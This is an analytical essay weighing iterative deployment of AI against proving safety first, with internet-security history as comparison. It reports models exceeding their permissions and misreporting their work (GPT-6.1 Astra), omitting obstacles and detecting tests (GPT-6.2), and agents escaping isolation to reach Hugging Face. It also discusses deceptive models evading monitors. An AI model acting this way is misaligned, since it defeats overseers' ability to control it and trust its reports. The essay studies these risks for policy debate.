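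Lawsuits over deaths make the charge concrete. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued that August, in *Raine v. OpenAI*. They allege that the chatbot encouraged his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing for GPT-4o, the model he used, into one week to launch ahead of Google. Seven more suits followed in California in November 2025, four of them over suicides. In December the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman killed by her son, sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had fed his delusions about her.

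In November 2025, OpenAI filed its formal answer to the Raines' lawsuit, denying that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It said that he had been at risk before he used ChatGPT, that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had broken the terms of service by getting around its safeguards and by using it as a minor without a parent's consent. Neither side's legal claims establish what caused any of the deaths. But OpenAI's defence fits awkwardly with the case for gradual release, because the company releases models partly to discover how people will really use them, and those people include teenagers who ignore the terms of service.

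On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It introduced parental controls the next month. This is the process that OpenAI's theory of gradual release describes. The failure was irreversible for the families, though not for society. The argument that small shocks are better than large ones is about harm across a population, and it is little help to the people who suffer the small shocks. Makers of ordinary software have mostly avoided liability for flaws in their products, so these suits may help determine who pays for the harm when a company learns this way.

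### How to tell a policy from a pretext

Outsiders can't observe OpenAI's motives, but they can judge its sincerity by its actions. Mowshowitz supports releasing models in steps for now, on condition that the developer also uses the process "to figure out when to stop". A sincere developer should therefore sometimes withhold a finished model because of the evidence, even when that is expensive. If a developer never does this, the evidence isn't affecting its decisions.

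The developer should also widen access when it has fixed a problem, rather than when a launch date arrives. And it should publish its failures, because other developers and the public can't adapt to failures they never hear about. When OpenAI announces that a model may be dangerously good at hacking, it also advertises the model as powerful, and some researchers suspected GPT-2's cautious launch of being a publicity stunt for that reason. An admission that a model misleads its users is better evidence of concern for safety, because it has much less value as advertising.

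### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. It had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. In internal tests the model sometimes exceeded its permissions without checking first, and it did not always accurately report what it had done. It was more deceptive than its predecessor, according to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

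According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the new model was less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up when a task became difficult. But she described a trade-off between making it more persistent and keeping it from unsafe or unauthorised actions. Customers would pay for an assistant that finishes hard jobs on its own, so OpenAI gave up commercial value by withholding the model.

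OpenAI also announced this at an awkward moment, the day before its annual developer conference. Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* that both OpenAI and Anthropic had been preparing in August to sell shares to the public. OpenAI did well on the test of whether a company will withhold a model because of evidence.

But a company that cared only about profit might have made the same decision. Few businesses want software that exceeds its permissions and then misreports what it did. OpenAI was also under scrutiny after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in July, and it had just paused some training of its most capable models. Discussing the company's earlier slowdown in August, Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios he thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned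 models, but also that more of its researchers would have left if it had not paused. Customers without GPT-6.1 could still use GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had begun releasing only weeks before.

The decision also gives little support to the idea that release exposes problems that tests miss. OpenAI found these faults in its own tests, before the public had used the model. Lessons from earlier releases may have helped OpenAI decide what to test for, but it did not rely on them to explain the decision.

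It is less clear whether OpenAI fixed the faults before widening access. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, less than two months after shelving GPT-6.1 and days before Anthropic's stock market debut. According to OpenAI's safety report, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting" its work.

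OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 for two faults, one of which was poor reporting to users. On this point GPT-6.2 was worse than GPT-6, the model customers already had, though it may still have improved on GPT-6.1. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes its good results harder to trust. A day after the release, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company now demanded stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and that this was slowing its releases. That may be true, but if GPT-6.2 met the new standard, the standard allows a model to become less candid about its work in at least one respect.

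OpenAI's record on publishing failures is better, with some gaps. It admitted faults that made GPT-6.1 look unreliable, and Mowshowitz credited it for disclosing unflattering results for GPT-6.2. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-6.1 had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the newspaper's report did not name the evaluations, as The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* pointed out. Without knowing the tests, the scores and the pass mark, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the model narrowly missed or fell far short, or whether the company would hold back another model with the same results.

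Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI a fair amount of credit but objected to a private company deciding whether its own potentially dangerous product reaches the public. Under the 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership can reject them, with oversight from a committee of the company's own board, so the executives who withheld GPT-6.1 could also have released it against the group's advice.

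## The case for proving safety first

OpenAI's method may be wrong even if the company is sincere. A developer that learns from failures has to let some happen, and once systems are powerful enough, those failures may do more harm than society can bear. David Robinson, who had just resigned from OpenAI's safety team, made this argument in "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", an essay published in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026.

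### An insider's objection

Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI. He helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). His team explained to outsiders what the engineers had built. He is not a programmer or data scientist, according to Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*. He joined the company sceptical of both AI's boosters and its doomsayers, and left unable to rule out catastrophe. He is therefore a good witness to how carefully OpenAI works, but less of an authority on whether future systems will escape control.

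Robinson argues mainly that trial and error, "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow in scale as systems become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) takes both remarks from TechCrunch's report on the essay. In an NPR interview, which appears in WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he said trial and error had worked well for chatbots. He thinks it no longer suits agents, models that take actions on computers by themselves. The distinction is sensible, because a chatbot's bad advice usually does no harm until a person acts on it, while an agent can do harm before anyone reads its output.

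Robinson wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, where several layers of checks guard against one person's mistake causing a disaster. He gave NPR the example of a mechanic who has slept badly and ticks the wrong box before a flight, an error that the airline's other checks should catch. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he wrote that OpenAI and its rivals have far less redundancy, although an irreversible loss of control over AI would do much more harm than any single meltdown.

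Robinson asks for two changes, which Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes. AI companies should rely more on safety experts from other fields. Before they build systems significantly more capable than today's, they also need new science to ensure that those systems will make safe choices when nobody is looking. Extra layers of checks would make trial and error safer, but companies would still rely on it. The demand for new science goes much further, since it would stop companies from building stronger systems until researchers had solved a problem that may take years. Robinson admits he is still working out how to put his approach into practice, according to C5N's *Renunció otro especialista en seguridad de OpenAI*.

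OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. According to Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026), it also told Bloomberg that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, announced earlier that week, supports OpenAI's claim that it holds models back. But OpenAI still decides for itself what it can safely manage, and Robinson complains that it judges badly. He told journalist Ezra Klein that the company repeatedly published warnings about dangerous models while it continued to train and deploy them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI seguía entrenando modelos de IA peligrosos pese a sus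 propias advertencias* (2026).

Robinson criticizes the policy of learning from customers, but he cites incidents that happened before any public release, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents got out of control during a test. These incidents are better evidence about how careful the company was than about that policy. They also pose a problem for his own side, because a rule that required proof of safety only before release would have come too late to prevent them.

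### When rarer failures cost more

A method can be worth using even if it fails periodically. Aircraft still crash occasionally, and people reasonably keep flying. It matters more whether failures become rarer faster than they become more severe. A small model can show how these two trends combine, using illustrative numbers because nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose that developers learn from each generation of AI, so the next is r times as likely to fail seriously, but that it can also do more, so a failure causes g times as much damage. The expected loss is the chance of a failure multiplied by the damage it would do, so it changes by a factor of rg with each generation. If r is 0.7, the expected loss falls by 9% per generation when g is 1.3 (rg = 0.91) but rises by 40% when g is 2 (rg = 1.4).

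Suppose the first generation has a 10% chance of a failure that costs $100 million, for an expected loss of $10 million. Ten generations later, the chance of failure has dropped to about 0.28%. If g is 1.3, a failure would then cost about $1.4 billion, and the expected loss would fall to $3.9 million. If g is 2, a failure would cost about $102 billion, and the expected loss would rise to $289 million.

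Failures become rarer at the same rate in both cases, so for most of that time the developer's record would look equally good. Its staff could count incidents and see that their repairs were working, but they would find it much harder to tell how much damage the next failure could do, because it hasn't happened yet. A falling number of incidents is therefore weak evidence that gradual release is keeping up with the risk.

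Gradual release could still work under this model. A developer could leave more time between generations, which should allow more repairs and lower r. It could also restrict what each system can reach, which would lower g. A supporter of iterative deployment could accept the model and conclude that companies should release systems more slowly. The model also leaves out the benefits of AI. If those grew faster than the expected loss, they might justify it.

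An irreversible failure doesn't fit this kind of accounting, because there is no next generation in which to apply the lesson. Suppose each release carries a 1% chance of such a failure, independent of the others. The chance of getting through 20 releases safely is 0.99^20, or about 82%, which leaves about an 18% chance of disaster. Robinson oversaw 12 launches in three and a half years, and at that rate one company would reach 20 in about six years.

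That calculation assumes that nobody learns anything between releases. If the risk instead starts at 1% and developers cut it by 30% with each release, the total risk stays below about 3.3%, however many releases follow. But developers can't learn how to reduce the risk from irreversible failures, since the first one ends the process. They have to learn from smaller failures, which works only if those failures resemble the irreversible ones and people can see them.

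### How the loop of trying, seeing and fixing can break

John Wentworth, an independent researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI to do what people intend), made a general version of this argument well before Robinson, in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). He observes that engineers in most fields try a design, see what goes wrong and improve it until it works. If this works for alignment, he thinks humanity will probably survive. He concludes that AI kills everyone mostly in futures where this process fails for some reason, so people who want to reduce that risk should concentrate on those futures.

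Someone could accept all of this advice about where to direct effort and still think that ordinary engineering will probably be enough, because the advice includes no estimate of how likely the loop is to fail. An argument against gradual release therefore has to include reasons to expect failure, and Wentworth and others offer several.

The loop could break if AI improves too quickly. Alignment researchers call this a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from manageable to far beyond human ability in perhaps months or weeks, possibly by improving itself. Developers might then have no time to apply what they learned from earlier systems, or find that those lessons no longer apply.

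Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI, raised this objection with OpenAI after Sam Altman showed him a draft of the company's 2023 plan for AGI. In comments he later published, Soares doubted that releasing weak systems would smooth out the sharp changes he expected, or spare the world from having to get something right on the first attempt. He suspected that the policy was a rationalisation for continuing enjoyable work on more capable AI. He also pointed out that developers can learn by studying the inner workings of the systems they already have, without releasing stronger ones.

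Altman's draft said that deploying weaker systems would help "avoid" a situation with only one chance to get things right. The published plan said "minimize", which leaves open the possibility that some of these situations might remain. Soares nevertheless thought Altman had mostly reworded the plan to allow for more views without engaging with the arguments.

Problems can also stay hidden even when progress is slow. Wentworth thinks this happens all the time in ordinary life, and that it requires no bad intentions. Suppose a developer trains a model to write software, rewarding it whenever a human reviewer approves the result. The model learns to write software that reviewers approve of. Much of it will be good, but some will contain faults that reviewers tend to miss. Each round of training removes the faults that people noticed and leaves the others, so the software looks better and better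 while the remaining faults become harder to find. More users would help if one of them eventually ran into a fault and recognised it, but not if everyone missed it for the same reason.

A deceptive system would be worse, because it would hide problems deliberately. It might pursue aims its developer didn't intend, but behave well for as long as it expected people to correct it. In The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*, Robinson warned that models are getting better at detecting tests and might behave differently in real use. Test awareness alone does not show that a model has hidden aims. But a developer that keeps punishing the deceptions it catches may end up with either an honest model or one that is better at avoiding detection, and the two could look the same from outside for some time.

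Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute, and Soares made the most sweeping version of the case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that engineers can experiment only on AI too weak to overpower humanity, but their methods must then work the first time on AI strong enough to do so, because nobody would be left to fix a failure. On this view, gradual release gives people practice, but only with AI that lacks the crucial ability to overpower them. They conclude that nobody should build AI with that ability using anything like current methods.

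Yascha Mounk, a political scientist, interviewed Soares about the book. In Persuasion's *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, Mounk says he thought Soares was too pessimistic in treating it as certain that AI would try to kill people, and too optimistic about persuading governments to stop everyone from building it.

Some researchers accept that the decisive attempt has to succeed the first time but argue that earlier experiments can inform it. Engineers landed people on the Moon on the first attempt, after years of tests and several partial rehearsals. Others object that feedback loops can work to different degrees. Some problems give faster and clearer feedback than others, and researchers can sometimes turn a hard problem into one they can test safely. For example, they can deliberately train a small model to deceive and then check whether their methods detect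 it.

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a later response to Wentworth, considers the most hopeful version of this. It asks whether developers could start with a fairly powerful AI that is more or less under control and accepts correction in situations like those it was trained on, then work carefully towards an AI that accepts correction everywhere. The essay is sympathetic to the idea, but still calls trying to build a superintelligence of that kind reckless and likely to fail.

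The argument from broken feedback loops is strongest against a developer that relies on customers' complaints, which reveal only visible, survivable failures. It is weaker against one that looks for hidden failures under controlled conditions and leaves itself time to act on them. But that developer could do most of its learning without a public release.

### What economists make of waiting

The argument so far leaves out the benefits society loses when it adopts a useful technology late, which is usually economists' first concern. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, weighed this loss against the risk of disaster.

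In their model, an economy has many sectors, and each can switch from an old technology to a new one whose productivity grows faster. Misuse of the new technology might also cause a disaster. Nobody knows at first whether it will, but society learns more over time. If disaster strikes, some sectors that have adopted the new technology may be unable to go back to the old one. The damage is larger when the technology is more productive, on the assumption that whatever makes a tool powerful also makes its misuse worse.

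Under these conditions, the best path is to adopt the technology gradually, typically speeding up as fears of a disaster recede. Waiting is valuable because a sector that has already switched may be unable to switch back when bad news arrives. Surprisingly, if the potential damage is large and rises in proportion to productivity, it's best to adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly, because faster growth also increases the harm from being stuck with the technology in a disaster.

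In this model, unregulated companies adopt AI too quickly because they receive the profits but don't pay for all of the harm. A single rule for the whole economy helps but generally doesn't fully correct this, because a disaster would do more damage in some sectors than in others. For instance, a regulator might let advertising agencies use a new AI system well before electricity companies can.

This supports Robinson's worry that more capable systems need more caution, and the assumption about damage plays a similar role to g in the small model above. But it doesn't support proving safety first. The best path in Acemoglu and Lensman's paper is gradual, with some sectors using the technology while others wait. OpenAI could reasonably say it has always recommended gradual adoption, but it would have to accept that a regulator should probably make it go slower than it wants to.

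The case for waiting also depends heavily on how society learns about the danger. In Acemoglu and Lensman's main analysis, society learns as time passes, whether or not it uses the technology more widely. If that is right, society loses fairly little by waiting to learn more. The economist Joshua Gans challenged the assumption in *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2025). He found that learning about harms by using AI generally favours faster adoption, because the harms come to light sooner. The case for faster adoption is stronger if society can later reverse it.

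The economists' disagreement is much like the one between OpenAI and its critics. Gans's result favours release if failures appear only in real use and society can undo them. Acemoglu and Lensman's caution makes more sense if researchers can find the failures without a release, or if nobody can undo them. Neither paper can establish which conditions hold for AI, and the answer may well differ from one harm to another. Misleading medical advice from a chatbot may come to light mainly in use, and a company can correct it. But researchers can test whether a model gives useful help with a biological weapon before anyone outside the company has access to the model, and nobody can take back such help once the model has given it.

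A regulator may know nothing about how a developer learns. Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) looks for rules that would protect society reasonably well even under the worst possible learning process. It finds that combining a fixed tax on risky research with a strict limit on experimentation can do this. The limit resembles a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which a company may test a product within set bounds. Such a rule lets the developer experiment without first proving safety, but doesn't rely on the developer to stop in time.

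### Nuclear power and aviation learned from accidents too

Robinson's examples of aviation and nuclear power are good ones, since few industries have better safety records than commercial aviation. But according to Tom's Hardware, both industries learned their lessons through disasters that killed thousands of people. They did not become safe by working everything out in advance.

In 1954, two Comets broke apart in flight. The Comet was the first jet airliner to enter commercial service, and regulators had approved its design. Investigators found that repeatedly pressurising the cabin had weakened the metal until it cracked, and engineers changed how they designed and tested fuselages. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, a valve stuck open, the operators misunderstood what was happening, and part of the reactor core melted. A valve of the same kind had stuck open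 at another American plant 18 months earlier without serious consequences, but the lesson had not reached the operators at Three Mile Island. After the accident, the industry set up an institute to help operators learn from other plants' experience.

This history supports the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that aircraft became safer mostly through use. It also supports Robinson, because neither industry relied only on learning from accidents. An outside authority had to approve an aircraft or reactor before it went into service, and investigators studied the failures that happened anyway. An AI company that only studied failures after release would be following a method that neither industry uses.

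The comparison with aircraft can also understate the risks of AI. A crash usually leaves the rest of the fleet intact, and an aircraft doesn't look for a way around its safety checks. Robinson worries about models that are better at getting out of a container than people are at keeping them in.

Redundancy may also protect less in AI. If two safeguards each miss one dangerous action in 100, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss one in 10,000. But if one safeguard is a model that monitors another model with similar training, both may miss the same actions, in which case the second safeguard adds very little. Aircraft designers face this problem too, but they know far more about why their parts fail.

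### Whether anyone could prove it

Aviation authorities generally ask for evidence, rather than proof, that a catastrophic failure of an aircraft's systems is extremely improbable, on the order of one in a billion flight hours. Nobody can fly a new design for billions of hours to check, so engineers estimate the probability from the design, the known failure rates of its parts and the ways those failures could combine.

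Nobody can yet do the same for a frontier model, because its behaviour comes from weights that no one wrote or fully understands. Developers have to rely mostly on testing, which takes a very large number of trials when failures are rare. If a model completes n independent trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show a rate below one in a million, a developer would need about three million trials without a failure. The trials would also have to resemble real use, and the model would have to behave the same way in both. A deceptive model would behave differently in tests, so the possibility of deception makes testing less reliable as well as making trial and error dangerous.

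Proving safety also requires a clear definition of safety. Robinson himself says the industry has failed even to define alignment, and Talking Points Memo questions whether the idea makes sense at all. If nobody can define or demonstrate the required safety, requiring proof first amounts to a ban on stronger systems. Yudkowsky and Soares would welcome a ban, but others would have to weigh its drawbacks. Wildavsky, for example, feared that a cautious society would lose protections against other dangers.

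Developers can support narrower claims much better. They may not be able to show that an agent will never try to attack another company's computers, but they can check whether it has a network connection, whose passwords it holds and who can switch it off. Engineers understand these parts of the system because people designed them. Such a claim can still be false, as when OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents reached Hugging Face, but an outsider can at least check it before the agent starts work.

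## What internet security learned from attacks

People could run programs on the early internet without anyone's approval, but several attacks led to changes that are still in use. These cases are the best support for learning from exploitation, although in most of them somebody knew about the weakness before the attack.

### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert T. Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released the Morris worm, a program that spread itself between computers. The internet then had about 60,000 computers. *Computer Security* (1989), a US General Accounting Office report to Congress, describes four ways the worm got in. It used a testing feature in Sendmail, a program that delivers email, and a flaw in Fingerd, a program that looks up information about users. It also guessed weak passwords and used a feature that let people move between trusted computers without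 typing a password.

The press reported that the worm infected 6,000 computers, a figure that came from applying MIT's infection rate to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who asked users about it thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate.

In *A Failure to Learn from the Past* (2003), the computer scientist Eugene Spafford reconstructed the response to the worm hour by hour. The worm reached the University of California, Berkeley, at about 10 p.m., and programmers there sent out a patch for Sendmail before six the next morning. That afternoon, Spafford's colleagues at Purdue University found that the worm had reinfected patched machines, because it could still enter through Fingerd. People at Berkeley and MIT had known for more than 12 hours that the Sendmail patch was not enough, but they hadn't told everyone else. Berkeley posted its final patches for both flaws about two days after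 the worm's release.

Poor communication caused much of the delay. Andy Sudduth of Harvard, whom Morris had phoned, posted instructions for stopping the worm in the middle of the first night, but overloaded machines held up his message for more than a day. Many sites disconnected from the network to protect themselves, which also cut them off from the fixes.

DARPA, the US defence research agency that had created the internet's forerunner, concluded that the network needed a place to report emergencies. It agreed with Carnegie Mellon University on 14 November to set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) and announced it on 6 December, according to Claims Journal (2015). Spafford attributes CERT's creation to another break-in, on 29 November. The dates suggest the worm gave DARPA the idea, though the later break-in may have sped up the process.

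CERT began with five staff, more than 100 specialists on call, and no power to compel anyone. William Scherlis, who helped lead DARPA's response, told Communications of the ACM that CERT's founders expected it to be one of many teams, because nobody would trust a single team enough. By the time of that article, an association formed in 1990 to connect such teams had 313 members in 68 countries.

The worm also led to technical changes. It had guessed passwords by encrypting lists of likely words and comparing the results with a file of encrypted passwords that any user of the machine could read. Later versions of Unix, the operating system on the infected computers, moved these passwords to a file that only administrators can read. But the type of flaw found in Fingerd, which accepted more input than it had room to store, remained common. Spafford found that these flaws, called buffer overflows,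 still made up more than a quarter of those newly reported 15 years later.

Within weeks of the worm, intruders broke into Mitre Corporation and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory through a flaw in a file-transfer program that Berkeley had patched in October, before the worm. Mitre had installed the patch on many of its computers but missed the one the intruders found. Livermore was still waiting for a vendor's version of the patch. Staff at another vendor told GAO that a single fix could mean preparing about 12 different patches, checking each for new flaws and sending them to thousands of customers, some of whom the company couldn't identify.

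### Stolen passwords and SSH

Early in 1995 someone used a password sniffer on the network of the Helsinki University of Technology. A sniffer records data as it passes through a network. The usual tools for logging in to a distant computer sent passwords unencrypted, so the intruder could read them. Tatu Ylönen, a researcher at the university, responded by reading up on cryptography and network programming. He had a replacement for those tools ready in three months, according to SC Magazine's *How a 1995 hacking incident led this researcher to create secure shell*.

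His program, SSH (Secure Shell), first uses public-key cryptography to let two computers agree on a secret key, even if someone is listening. It then encrypts everything they exchange, including the password. In *SSH*, Ylonen (1996) presented the program as a replacement for five older tools, including two that the Morris worm had used to move between trusted machines.

Ylönen released SSH and its source code for free in July 1995. By the end of the year it had an estimated 20,000 users in 50 countries, according to the publisher O'Reilly. *Five SSH Facts* (ASIS International, 2017) reports that almost every data centre in the world used it by 2017. Ylönen's company sells SSH products, so he has an interest in such claims, but SSH did become the standard way to manage a remote server.

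SSH worked so well partly because it changed the design that made the theft possible, instead of repairing a single flaw. People could also adopt it without waiting for their computer's manufacturer. The attack in Helsinki taught experts little about the danger, because CERT had already warned in February 1994 that sniffers had captured login details for tens of thousands of systems. The necessary cryptography also existed, and the attack gave a capable person a reason to use it. This is much better evidence that people act on what happens to them than that failures reveal dangers nobody knew about.

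### Microsoft after Code Red and Nimda

In July 2001 a worm called Code Red attacked Microsoft's web server software through a flaw that the company had patched about a month earlier. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the worm infected more than 359,000 computers on 19 July alone. Nimda followed in September. It spread by email, through shared folders and through infected websites, and it could also enter through back doors that a successor of Code Red had left on computers whose owners hadn't cleaned them up properly.

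On 15 January 2002, Bill Gates sent every full-time Microsoft employee a memo on "Trustworthy Computing", which said that security now came before new features. Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* says that attacks including Code Red and Nimda led to the memo.

Expertise inside the company also mattered. Michael Howard, a security specialist at Microsoft, recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 Years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that he spent two hours in December 2001 explaining vulnerabilities to Bill Gates and gave him a copy of *Writing Secure Code*, which Gates had read by the following Monday. Howard's knowledge was available to Microsoft before the worms, but the worms probably made its leaders much more willing to listen.

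Many people doubted that the memo would change much. It launched Microsoft's third security initiative in a year, according to *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing* (Cherry, 2002). The Register complained that Microsoft had endured years of public humiliation before it made a simple change to stop malicious programs from launching automatically in Outlook, its email program. An analyst quoted in *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative* (Swoyer, 2002) said the company had patched one program after another without reconsidering the architecture that kept letting attackers in.

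The memo did lead to expensive changes. Microsoft planned to stop development for February 2002 while 7,000 programmers took security training, according to a New York Times report cited on a USENIX conference slide. In 2004 it made a new process, the Security Development Lifecycle, compulsory for most of its products. Developers had to work out how an attacker might approach a design, avoid certain error-prone functions, scan their code with automated tools and pass a final security review before release. Code Red therefore helped lead Microsoft to gather evidence about security before release, though the full process came about three years later.

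Ten years after the memo, security experts inside and outside Microsoft said in Silicon UK's *Microsoft's Trustworthy Computing* that Windows had become harder to break into. Their opinion is useful evidence, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the new process, because defensive tools and attackers' targets also changed over that decade.

### Slammer and Blaster

The Slammer worm began spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday, 25 January 2003. It attacked Microsoft's SQL Server database software and a smaller version that came inside many other products, so some owners didn't know they had the software. According to Moore and colleagues' first report, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, the number of infected machines initially doubled every 8.5 seconds, compared with every 37 minutes for Code Red.

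Moore and colleagues counted at least 75,000 Slammer infections. A worm starting from one machine needs about 16 doublings to reach that number, which would take less than two and a half minutes at Slammer's initial rate and about ten hours at Code Red's. Slammer slowed down as it clogged the networks it was using, but it still infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

Slammer spread fast because it was small enough to fit into a single 404-byte packet. An infected machine could send out thousands of copies a second to random addresses without waiting for a reply, while Code Red had to open a connection to each possible victim and wait for an answer.

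Slammer's traffic overwhelmed networks, though the worm contained no instructions to damage files. Airlines cancelled flights, cash machines stopped working, and data-entry terminals failed at the emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. Within an hour, administrators at many sites had blocked the worm's traffic. This relieved their networks but didn't limit the spread, because the worm had already reached almost every machine it could infect.

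In July 2002, a security researcher named David Litchfield found the flaw that Slammer later exploited, and Microsoft released a patch before the flaw became public. The disclosure process had largely worked, and owners had about six months to install the patch before Slammer spread. But many didn't, and Slammer even infected some of Microsoft's own servers.

Researchers had predicted worms of this kind, too. In *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) warned that attackers could rapidly take control of vast numbers of computers. All three later worked on the Slammer study, which concluded that administrators could not respond fast enough by hand and that defences against worms had to be automatic.

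Owners had even less time to patch their computers before Blaster. Microsoft released a patch for a serious Windows flaw on 16 July 2003, and the worm appeared 26 days later, on 11 August. It spread without any action by the user, and Microsoft later estimated that it had infected at least eight million computers. The flaw was also in Windows Server 2003, which Microsoft had released that April. Its programmers had missed the flaw despite their security training before the release.

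In October 2003, Microsoft began releasing most patches on a fixed day each month so that administrators could plan to test and install them. Service Pack 2 for Windows XP, released in August 2004, turned on a firewall by default and strongly encouraged owners to accept automatic updates. The firewall blocked unexpected connections, so it could stop a worm like Blaster even on a machine without the patch. The firewall and automatic updates made security depend less on millions of people acting promptly.

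### How one victim's lesson reached everyone else

Most victims of the Morris worm had not known whom to tell. CERT gave later victims a place to report, but reporting a flaw privately to a vendor did not ensure that the vendor would fix it. Some researchers preferred to publish what they found on Bugtraq, a mailing list founded in 1993, partly to force vendors to act. The list also spread remedies, and someone forwarded Ylönen's announcement of SSH to it within a week. The conflict between secrecy and publication led to coordinated disclosure with a deadline, in which researchers report a flaw privately and give the vendor a set time to fix it before they publish.

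The next improvement was to give each flaw a shared name. A flaw could have one name in a vendor's notice, another in a public database and a third in a program that scanned computers for known problems. An administrator might not realise that all three referred to the same flaw. In 1999 MITRE, a US non-profit, launched the list of CVE numbers to end this confusion. A scanner can now report the CVE number of a flaw it finds, and the machine's owner can use that number to look up the patch and see whether anyone is exploiting the flaw.

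A shared catalogue also let researchers study thousands of flaws together. *Vulnerability Type Distributions in CVE* (2006) used the catalogue to track which kinds of flaw were becoming more common. The study warned that the reports came from researchers with different goals and interests. A rise in reports of one kind of flaw may therefore mean that more people were looking for it.

Bug bounties pay people who report software flaws to the maker. Netscape offered one for its web browser in 1995, and many large software companies later followed. A bounty gives a researcher a reason to spend weeks looking for a flaw that no criminal has used yet, and to sell it to the maker instead of to an attacker. If a company has to offer far more than it used to before anyone reports a serious flaw, such flaws have probably become harder to find.

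All three institutions made learning less dependent on attacks, since vendors can learn much the same lesson from a flaw that a researcher reports as from one that a worm exploits. The institutions also helped some attackers. Weaver, Staniford and colleagues note in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* that Slammer's author borrowed code from a published exploit. GAO had observed the same difficulty in 1989, writing that each widely distributed fix starts a race between intruders and the people who have to install it.

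### Whether software gets safer with age

In 2006 two security specialists debated on Bugtraq whether a long history of flaws should count against a program. Christey (2006), in *On product vulnerability history and vulnerability complexity*, pointed out that recent flaws in Sendmail, one of the Morris worm's targets, were complex and hard to spot, as one would expect if attackers and reviewers had already found the easy ones. Cowan (2006) replied that a product's past record is among the best predictors available, because its security changes only when something outside intervenes, such as a developer learning about security.

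Ozment and Schechter ran the best direct test of the question in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They studied OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers had long prioritized security and also produced the most widely used version of SSH. Starting with version 2.3, from May 1998, they followed 15 versions over seven and a half years.

The researchers merged OpenBSD's own list of flaws with four public databases, then worked out a start and end date for each flaw by hand. To find the start date, they searched older source code for the first version that contained the flaw, and chose the earliest possible date if in doubt. The end date was the day someone reported the flaw publicly or first tried to repair it, whichever came earlier. These dates let them track the flaws in a fixed body of old code separately from those that programmers added later.

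Of the 140 flaws reported, 62% had been in the code from the start. People reported 58 of these original flaws in the first half of the study and 28 in the second, a statistically significant decline. A model fitted to the data estimated that the expected rate fell from about one every 20 days at the start to one every 42 days at the end, and that people had found about two thirds of the original flaws.

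This is good evidence that finding and repairing flaws makes old code safer, but the improvement was slow. The median lifetime of the original flaws was at least 2.6 years, measured from the release of version 2.3. The true figure must be higher, because nobody could count the flaws that were still hidden. An attacker who found one of the flaws first could exploit it. Users depended heavily on this slow process, because 61% of the code in the last version had not changed since the first.

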